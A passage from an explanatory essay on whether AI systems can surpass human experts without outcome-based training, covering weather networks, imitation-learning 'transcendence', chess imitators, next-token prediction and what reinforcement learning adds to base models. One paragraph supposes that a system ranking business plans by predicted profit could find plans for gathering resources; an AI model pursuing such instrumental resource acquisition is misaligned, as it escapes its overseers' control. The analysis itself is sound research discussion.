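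FGN's forecasts can't change the record, so this training never rewards it for influencing the world. Late in training, FGN forecasts up to eight steps ahead, and training adjusts the early steps based on the errors they cause later. This resembles how outcome-based training credits an early move for a later success, but here an early step can affect only FGN's own later predictions. Alet and colleagues found that this stage helped but wasn't essential.

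However, ERA5, the record that many of these networks learn from, depends partly on a physical model as well as on measurements, as *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) notes. One could therefore call the physical model a demonstrator. But the record describes each day using measurements from around that time, which no forecast made a week earlier could use. A network that learns to predict the record can therefore forecast better than the physical model that helped to build it.

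McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026), in *WP-MIP*, compared ten-day forecasts for 2024 from weather services around the world. For temperatures about five kilometers up, most of the AI models had average errors similar to or smaller than those of the best physical model, the European Centre's. Some of this success comes from blurring. When a network can't predict where a small storm will be, it can lower its expected error by smoothing the storm away. The Chinese model with the lowest errors after day 7 blurred its forecasts the most. The AI models also covered only some of the quantities that weather services need, so they couldn't fully replace the physical ones.

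Results for hurricanes are more impressive. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model uses the same design as FGN and learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It can make a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures for one storm.

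After each season, the US National Hurricane Center scores its official forecasts, which are made by human experts, alongside those of the models. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in 2025 DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecasts at predicting the paths of Atlantic storms 12 to 72 hours ahead. The Center's forecasters had begun using AI models that season, so the official forecasts already had some help from AI. The forecasters still did better than the models at predicting when a storm would suddenly strengthen.

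The gap in predicting paths grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model was up to 30% more accurate than the official forecasts five days ahead, for storms up to early September. It predicted storm strength about as accurately as they did. Part of the Center's disadvantage comes from deliberately giving up a little accuracy to keep its forecasts steady between updates, which makes evacuations easier to plan.

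### Narrow systems that don't act

The best of these networks surpass human experts or physical models at particular tasks without outcome-based training, and they have no evident instrumental drives. FGN computes the next snapshot and stops, and nothing in its training gave it a goal that more hardware or continued operation would help it achieve. We can learn little from the absence of drives, though, because a network that can output only temperatures and wind speeds has no more opportunity to gather resources than AlphaGo Zero had on a Go board.

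Defenders of Byrnes's argument can fairly reply that these systems are narrow and don't act, whereas he means feats that an AI performs on its own. But the claim then becomes that a system needs outcome-based training to surpass people at deciding what to do across many situations, rather than to surpass them at anything.

Narrow systems may become broader. DeepMind's hurricane model already predicts both the path and the strength of a storm, which used to require separate models, and developers could train a network on many more kinds of records. But general-purpose systems haven't caught up with specialized ones. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that leading coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they had access to databases of sequences and structures, but much worse when they didn't. The agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their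 own attempts.

More importantly, these systems don't act, though that depends on how people use them. If a network predicts how tightly a molecule will bind to a virus, a simple program can run it on a million molecules and pick the one with the tightest predicted binding. The combined system chooses by expected consequences, even though neither part learned from outcomes. If it ranked business plans by predicted profit instead, it would be the kind of search that Bostrom expected to find plans for gathering resources.

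## How an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates

Weather networks can surpass human forecasters because they learn from measurements rather than from the forecasters. A language model learns mostly from what people wrote, and Byrnes's argument depends on something like the assumption that it can therefore do no better than the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this limit holds and when it fails. They use "transcendence" to mean that a model trained only to imitate scores higher than every one of its demonstrators.

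### The average of the demonstrators

Their setting has $k$ demonstrators. Given an input $x$, such as a question or a chess position, demonstrator $i$ gives the output $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good that output is. The researchers use it only for scoring, and the model never sees it in training. On test inputs drawn from a distribution $p_{\text{test}}$, the expected reward of any predictor $f$ is

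$$R_{\text{test}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

and a trained model $\hat f$ achieves transcendence if

$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) > \max_{i} R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

Transcendence is a fairly low bar. The model has to beat the best demonstrator's overall score by any margin, but it doesn't have to beat anyone at their own specialty. Byrnes denies only that imitation can take a system far beyond people, so he could accept many cases of transcendence.

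The first result in the paper supports the limit. Suppose every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the output for any given input. A perfect imitator reproduces the frequencies in its data, so it learns the average of the demonstrators:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If three demonstrators score 50%, 60% and 70% on a test, an imitator that copies one of them at random on each question will score 60% on average. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so on any test, this kind of imitator's average score can't exceed its best demonstrator's.

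The proof assumes that the model gives each output as often as it occurs in the data. Whoever runs the model can choose otherwise. Language models usually have a temperature setting, $\tau$, which changes the learned probabilities before the model draws from them:

$$P_\tau(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)^{1/\tau}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model's output probabilities are unchanged. As the temperature approaches 0, the model gives its most probable output every time. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward outputs the model already favors, without further training. A low temperature isn't always sufficient for transcendence, but Zhang and colleagues proved that it is necessary in their setting.

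### Outvoting individual mistakes

An imitator that always chooses the most probable output is in effect taking a vote among the people it imitates. The vote cancels mistakes that different people make independently, so the imitator can outperform them all. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill denoising.

Suppose 101 people answer a long list of true-or-false questions, and each person has a 60% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others. For each question, the model learns what share of them answered "true". At a temperature of 1 it is right 60% of the time, like any of the people. At a temperature near 0 it gives the majority's answer, which is right whenever at least 51 people are:

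$$\sum_{j=51}^{101}\binom{101}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,101-j} \approx 0.98$$

With only 5 people, the majority would be right 68% of the time.

Now suppose people tend to get the same questions wrong. Half the questions are easy, and each person has a 90% chance of getting one right. The other half are misleading, and the chance is 30%. Everyone still averages 60%, but the majority is now right on nearly all the easy questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. The low-temperature model therefore scores about 50%, which is worse than the people it imitates, and adding more of them wouldn't help. At a temperature of 1, the model would still score 60%.

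With enough demonstrators, the low-temperature score is therefore the share of questions whose most common answer is right. If a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even though few people know it. Abreu and colleagues showed this with a network of roughly 54,500 facts about some 25,000 fictional people, places and other things. Each of their artificial experts believed the true version of a fact with a fixed probability, and otherwise believed a version with the wrong name in it. The researchers turned the experts' beliefs into short paragraphs and used them to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

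When 100 experts were each right on 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of them correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the true version while the other 80 give many different false ones, so the true version is usually the most common. This worked because the researchers made the experts' errors independent, but they acknowledge that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions about it.

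### Chess players as demonstrators

Zhang and colleagues tested this with real people's mistakes by training networks with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The networks were given each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next one, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different levels.

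At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its players. The network with the lowest cap therefore exceeded that cap by up to 500 points, a large difference in chess.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. In games played by the network with the cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This is expected if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, because the vote matters most where some of them would blunder. At the lower temperature, the network also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%.

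To explain the third network's failure, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random slips. On this account, players rated 1500 lack something that most of their peers also lack, so a vote among them can't supply it. Zhang and colleagues also found that players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher caps. That fits the explanation but hardly proves it, since the comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat.

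Another set of networks shows the effects of both independent and shared mistakes. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of players at a particular level. All nine play better than the players they learned from. The developers compare playing the 1100 version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But when a player makes a terrible mistake, such as losing the queen for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. In those positions the network gives the blunder the highest probability, so a low temperature would preserve it.

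Imitators of top chess players can fall well short of them. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network with 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion games by players rated at least 1800, then on games by players rated at least 2200. It reached a rating of 1890 on a scale set by Stockfish. Badanin then made 14 copies and trained each on the games of one leading player, past or present. None became clearly stronger, and all remained far weaker than the grandmasters they imitated. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games improved the most at predicting its player's moves, but its rating fell to 1850.

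A plausible reason is that grandmasters calculate many moves ahead before choosing one, and the game record contains only the choice. The network has to produce the same move in a single pass, without access to the calculation. Its size is probably not the main obstacle. Badanin cites a network with 270 million parameters that learned from an engine's evaluations of moves and reached 2895 on Lichess without any search. Lichess uses a different rating scale, but Badanin considers the gap large. The theory assumes a perfect imitator with unlimited data, and real imitators can be much worse.

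### Learning from whoever knows

A vote gives every demonstrator the same weight on every question. People don't write equally about everything, however, and they tend to write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues call the benefit of this skill selection. Let $g(i \mid x)$ be the probability that a text about $x$ came from demonstrator $i$. A perfect imitator then learns a weighted average, with weights that change from subject to subject:

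$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x)$$

A model that has learned from one lawyer and one doctor can outscore both on a test that is half law and half medicine. If each person is right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about both fields, the model also scores 60% at a temperature of 1. But if each of them writes 80% of the text about their own field, the model is right $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 78\%$ of the time in both fields at the same temperature. It then beats both people on the whole test, though each still beats it in their own field.

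Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_x(f_a)$ for the expected reward of $a$ on input $x$. The model beats $a$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big] > 0$$

because the model differs from $a$ only where it follows $b$ instead. Swapping the letters gives the condition for beating $b$, and adding the two together gives

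$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

On average, then, the demonstrator who is better on a subject must also write more about it. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If $a$ is right 90% of the time on every subject, $b$ is right 80% of the time, and $a$ writes 80% of the text, the condition holds but the model scores only 88%. The model can surpass both by selection only if each is better than the other on some subject.

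The experiment on selection used invented facts divided into 5,000 clusters, and each expert knew about some of the clusters. Even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts, a model could learn nearly all of them if there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. Accuracy fell when the experts wrote more about facts they didn't know. Selection is probably a large part of why a language model can discuss both cryptography and Dostoevsky, but this is superiority in breadth, which even Byrnes's argument allows.

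### Combining what different people know

A model might also answer a question that none of its demonstrators could. Suppose one person knows who wrote a film's screenplay and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's screenwriter won, but a model that learned both facts might. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalization".

Researchers trained a language model with a billion parameters on single facts, plus 80,000 examples of two-step facts in which one expert knew both halves. They then tested it on two-step questions whose halves belonged to different experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that ignores the first step and gives the most common answer to the second, such as the award that turns up most often. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model could write down the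 intermediate name before answering, it got over 60%. This turns the task back into selection, because some expert could answer each half separately.

The researchers argue that a model should learn to combine facts instead of memorizing each two-step example separately. Memorizing requires storing every example, while combining requires storing only the single facts, plus some fixed amount of added complexity for learning to chain them. If training favors simpler solutions, the model should learn to combine facts once there are more two-step examples than single facts. The experiment seems to have met this condition, with 80,000 examples and about 54,500 single facts, yet the model still got most of the questions wrong when it couldn't write anything down. Training evidently favored simplicity less than the researchers assumed, or chaining added more complexity.

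Even a perfect score would have shown only modest novelty, because although no single expert knew the answers, any two with the right facts could have found them by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework "does not capture the idea of skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Those are the abilities that matter most to Byrnes. Still, some discoveries consist of combining facts from fields whose specialists never meet, and this research doesn't show how far a model could take this with millions of demonstrators.

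### Text that records more than its authors worked out

All these results assume that text is the product of its author's skill. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPTs are a type of language model), the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) pointed out that much text isn't. He was answering the claim that training on human text would not push a system to acquire abilities that people lack.

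Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. Someone can write the entry "8051, 83, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but to predict the rest of the entry from 8051, a model has to find the factors. No known method can do this for very large primes, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to do it.

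More ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper records what researchers learned by running an experiment. A news story reports events that perhaps nobody was clever enough to foresee. People may also spend hours writing a passage that a model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation per word. In all these cases, better prediction would take more ability than the author had, so the training loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level.

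Like the weather networks, language models are trained partly to predict facts about the world. When a text reports a measurement, training pushes the model to predict what was measured. Human skill doesn't limit how well the model can do this, even though a person wrote the text.

### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea directly, using 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each abstract with a different result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. Experts and language models then had to pick the real one. A model's choice was the version with the lower perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the model's average loss per token on that version. The test therefore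 measures how well a model predicts text, which is what pretraining improves.

Fifteen models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only answers from people who rated themselves in the top fifth for expertise on the question raised the human score to 66.2%. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation. When Luo and colleagues showed the models only the altered sentences, their accuracy dropped sharply, so they must have been using the background and methods too. Questions that were hard for people were only slightly more likely to be hard for the models, which suggests that the models weren't simply reproducing expert judgment.

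A weakness of using published abstracts is that their opening sentences were written after the results were known, so they may contain hints that no one would have before an experiment. The human experts read the same sentences, though, and performed worse.

A smaller experiment removes most doubts about where the ability came from. Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63% on the same test, about as well as the experts, and a version with 774 million parameters beat them. Both models learned only to predict the next token, without rewards, from papers written before the test abstracts appeared. This is good evidence that a model trained only to imitate human text can be more accurate than human experts, at least when choosing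 between two possible results.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. Leading off-the-shelf models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance. But a model fine-tuned for the task and able to look up related papers got 64.4% right on a difficult subset, while human experts working in groups of five got 48.9%, no better than chance. *SciPredict* (2026) covers experiments in the natural sciences. Experts were right about 20% of the time, and some models did marginally better. But the experts were much better at recognizing which results they could predict. They got 80% right when they judged a question feasible and 5% when they judged it infeasible, whereas the models could barely tell the two kinds of question apart. So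 models have clearly beaten experts in neuroscience and, after special training, in AI research, but their advantage across the natural sciences is small or absent.

### From the training target to the trained model

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the target of pretraining isn't capped at the human level, but not that a real network will get close to that target. A critic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to believe existing designs could ever predict that well with realistic amounts of data and computing power. A network of limited size will tend to learn whatever lowers its loss most for the capacity it uses. Learning how people usually argue lowers the loss on a great many pages, while learning to factor large numbers would lower it on very few.

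Other commenters objected that the post's title is about what GPTs are, while its argument is only about what they are trained to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar distinction, and adds that people are predictors too, because brains learn to predict their next sensory input. You can't learn much about how a person does mathematics from that fact. Similarly, you can't tell from the training target alone whether a model reaches its answers by reproducing human reasoning or in some other way.

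One commenter explained the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection to using a predictor to produce long texts. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text that people wrote. When the model continues its own text instead, each small error takes it further from human writing, and later errors build on earlier ones. Another commenter replied that people also make mistakes as they write, then notice and correct them. Today's models can produce long, coherent work, but most have also had outcome-based training, so we can't infer from their success how well a pure imitator could do this.

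A predictor may also have abilities that don't appear in what it writes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who plays a man she knows well. If she can guess which mistakes he would make, she can act them out without being prone to them herself. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Maia-2, a single network that predicts the moves of chess players at whatever rating the user selects. They chose more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at a high one.

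They first trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal state for 172 features of the position, such as a threat to the queen. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, and this hardly varied with the rating Maia-2 was set to. Even when Maia-2 was about to overlook a threat, its internal state encoded the threat. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, 8.2% of the network, to output the best move. At the lowest ratings, the network now found the best move in 82.8% of positions it hadn't trained on, up from 14.4%. Maia-2 had learned much more than its play as a beginner showed, but the extra skill wasn't superhuman, since it had learned from strong players too and already found these moves when set to a high rating.

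Something similar may apply to language models. When a base model continues an expert's forecast, the best prediction includes the expert's likely mistakes, but when it continues the results section of the finished paper, the best prediction is whatever most probably happened. So a base model that predicts experimental results better than neuroscientists do could still sound no more knowledgeable than a neuroscientist when asked to write like one.

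## What outcome-based training adds to a base model

Maia-2 had learned to play much better chess than it played when imitating a beginner, and a base model trained on millions of proofs may likewise be capable of better mathematics than it usually produces. Training such a model on outcomes might give it new abilities, or it might only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Byrnes's argument depends on which is true, because if the training only makes existing abilities reliable, imitation supplied them and there may be other ways to bring them out. The claim that superhuman systems need outcome-based training becomes more plausible if that training creates new abilities.

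### How a model learns from checked answers

Most experiments on this question use verifiable-answer rewards and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of $G$ attempts, often 8 or 16, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then scores each attempt against the rest of its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write this score, called the advantage, as

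$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. As in the basic policy gradient, training raises or lowers the probability of every token in an attempt according to the attempt's advantage. The slightly changed model then writes new attempts at other problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

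GRPO differs from the basic policy gradient in several ways, such as limiting how far a single update can move the model. It also divides by $\sigma_r$, which makes rare successes count for more. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each has an advantage of about +1.7. A single right attempt out of 16 has an advantage of about +3.9.

If all the attempts fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. This happens often with hard problems. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains no correct one with probability $(1-p)^G$. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that with groups of 8, 43% of groups contain no correct attempt when the model succeeds 10% of the time, and 98.4% when it succeeds 0.2% of the time. At the lower rate, only about one group in 63 contains anything to learn from. For a solution that the model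 writes once in a million attempts, it would be about one group in 125,000.

AlphaGo Zero could learn from its games even when both players were moving at random, because one side wins every game of Go. A model attempting a hard mathematics problem may never produce a correct solution to learn from, so the ability of the base model matters a great deal.

Reinforcement learning can improve even a weak base model, though. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on models taken from very early in pretraining. One of them, trained on only 4 billion tokens, solved about 2% of a set of school-level word problems on the first try before reinforcement learning and about 18% after it.

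### Counting the problems a model can reach

A higher score on the first try can't tell us whether a model has gained an ability or become more reliable. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $p$, it succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For a problem with a success rate of 0.2%, this gives 40% with 256 attempts and 87% with 1,024.

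Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with ten attempts at each problem, the first model will almost certainly solve both, and the second will still solve only one. A trained model should stay ahead of its base model when both have many attempts if training creates new abilities, but its lead should shrink as the number of attempts grows if training only makes existing solutions more likely.

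Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained versions of the same models, on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained versions did better on the first try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set, the largest base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. They found similar results on programming problems and problems with images.

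Guessing could explain part of this, because answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In an easier set, there were 25 problems that the base model had each solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. The same was true of 5 out of 6 AIME problems, excluding one ambiguous case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

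As Yue and colleagues point out, a program that emits random tokens would eventually write a correct proof, so pass@k is evidence of ability only when $k$ is a practical number of attempts. Even then, someone or something has to recognize the correct attempt.

The researchers conclude that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. The base model solved nearly every AIME problem that the trained model solved. In a second test, which covered only two problems, the trained model's answers were as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical answers.

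Zhou offers a plausible explanation for why training can make a model solve fewer problems. Training on easier problems changes the whole network and makes it more confident in its usual approach everywhere. A rare correct solution to a hard problem can then disappear before training has ever sampled it, even though the failed attempts at that problem don't themselves push the model towards wrong answers. Zhou tested a remedy on a model with 7 billion parameters. If the base model failed all eight attempts at a problem, training kept the model close to its original behavior on that problem, and used GRPO on the rest. This gave better results than ordinary GRPO both on the first try and with many attempts. At least some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found therefore comes from a fixable flaw in the method, and is little evidence of what rewards can teach.

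### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's most likely solutions even more likely, a better way of sampling from the base model might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), using what they call the power distribution. If the base model writes a complete answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$, their method aims to produce it with probability proportional to $p(x)^{\alpha}$. They set $\alpha$ to 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely as the other.

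Unlike sampling from the power distribution, lowering the temperature adjusts the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a proof can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single complete proof. Opening B has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two different proofs, each with a probability of 0.3. The most likely complete proof therefore begins with A. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 0.25 weights the openings by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so B is chosen 84% of the time. The power distribution weights them by $0.4^4$ and $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, so A is chosen 61% of the time. The power distribution favors steps that lead to individual completions with high probability, which resembles planning, although no reward is involved.

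Nobody can compute this distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it by having the model revise its text. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites the text from a random point onwards. The new version replaces the old one with a probability that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. After ten revisions, the model goes on to the next block. The method needs no answer key, but the model has to write almost nine times as many tokens as it otherwise would.

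These are the percentages of problems that one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved on the first try:

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

In mathematics, power sampling produced 87% of the improvement that training did, and low temperature alone produced two thirds. The programming result is less impressive than it looks, because Karan and Du compared their method with a model trained with GRPO only on mathematics. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, this training lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the trained version was easy to beat.

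Others have since made the method faster. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, estimate how promising each possible next token is from a few short continuations. Their version is more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's and matches or beats GRPO in several comparisons. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, found that most of the model's tokens are nearly certain and that the few uncertain ones tend to occur close together. Revising the text around those uncertain tokens was up to 12.6 times faster, with similar or better accuracy.

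Many of these results come from Qwen2.5 models, which are unusual. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, their mathematics scores improve even when the rewards are unrelated to whether an answer is right. Such training raises the share of answers in which the models reason by writing code from about 65% to over 90%, and answers of this kind already tended to score better. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the improvement comes from ability the models already had. This makes Qwen2.5 a poor choice for testing whether rewards can teach anything new.

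### The trained model's choices

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave power sampling a harder test. (This is a different team from the one that trained chess imitators in *Transcendence*.) They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters. On the first try, the model solved 10.0% of the problems before GRPO and 19.3% after.

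Power sampling recovered almost none of this improvement. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, slightly worse than ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, only slightly better than always choosing the most probable token (13.3%). In both years, a model twice the size did worse with power sampling than when it always chose the most probable token. AIME answers are long, and revision made the model more likely to repeat itself or never reach a final answer.

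Even on the easier MATH-500 problems, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the improvement from training, depending on the model. This may be so far below Karan and Du's 87% mainly because they measured from sampling at a temperature of 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured from sampling at 0.6. Much of the gain that made power sampling look like a substitute for reinforcement learning probably came from lowering the temperature.

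Zhang and colleagues then looked for the places where the trained model behaves differently. They ran both models on the same text as it was being generated. When the models agreed on the most likely next token, the researchers sampled from the base model. When the models disagreed, they used the trained model's most likely token. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet the combination solved 18.4% of the problems on the first try, recovering 90.5% of the improvement from training.

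These answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four percent means the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each. The base model continued from each of those choices, and its answers became almost twice as long as before.

Part of the effect comes from the first word. The trained model starts its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the improvement. The later choices matter more, and they are hard to imitate with a rule. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking a step, about 5.7 times per answer, but when Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell to 4.5%. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave only 14.7%. So the model has to make the right choices at the important points in an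 answer, and a habit of checking its work or knowledge of where those points are isn't enough.

This fits a view that Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, takes from an earlier study of how such models work internally. On this view, a base model has learned from people how to press on, backtrack, reexamine an assumption or try another strategy, and reinforcement learning teaches it when to do each. That describes the token experiment well. But I hesitate to say that reinforcement learning merely brings out existing ability, because knowing when to abandon an approach is much of what separates a strong mathematician from a weak one.

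With 256 attempts, the base model and the trained model solved almost the same share of the AIME problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues' results would predict. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a statistically clear lead over the trained model but not over the base model. The trained model's choices are evidently more useful than its own pass@256 indicates, because that score is also lowered by how repetitive its attempts have become. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created reasoning the base model could never produce.

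The experiment also weakens another of Byrnes's arguments, that reinforcement learning has changed models little compared with imitation. He infers this because trained models still reason mostly in ordinary language, even though a reward for the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. But Zhang and colleagues nearly doubled a model's score while the base model wrote 96% of the text. Readable reasoning is good evidence that a model still uses human concepts, but weaker evidence that its judgment has stayed the same.

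### Evidence for new ability

Cai and colleagues tried to get past the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. They gave each of five models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They then trained each model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to twenty problems, ten that it had barely solved and ten that it had just missed. After that, the model went through ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

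On average, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO without it lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. In total across the five models, the base versions left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. The total fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed on 38 problems that the base versions could solve.

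There are two reasons for caution. Training on the teacher's solutions is a form of distillation, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model's reasoning raises pass@k at every $k$, so the main comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the teacher and how much from the rewards. The base models' scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of the MATH500 problems on the first try, whereas Zhang and colleagues' base model of the same family and size solved about 76%. Something in the setup may have kept the models from using abilities they already had, in which case part of the gain came from adapting to the setup. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO even beat the curriculum on two of the three tests.

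Longer training might also produce new ability. Byrnes discusses *ProRL*, a 2025 paper from Nvidia, which reports that a model given prolonged reinforcement learning solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. He is open to the idea but doubts that the paper proves it. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. This would look like an entirely new ability on pass@k, even though the base model could already get each step right some of the time.

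Training for more steps doesn't by itself settle whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for MAI-Thinking-1 to keep producing gains over many thousands of steps, but the learning curves it shows are for pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, which rises in either case.

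Reinforcement learning seems more likely to produce new abilities by combining skills. Yuan and colleagues (2025, cited by Zhang and colleagues) report that models can learn new skills this way. For example, a model that can compute $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ can learn to compute $f(g(x))$. Whether this counts as creating ability depends partly on the definition, since most new proofs also consist of known steps in an order that nobody had tried.

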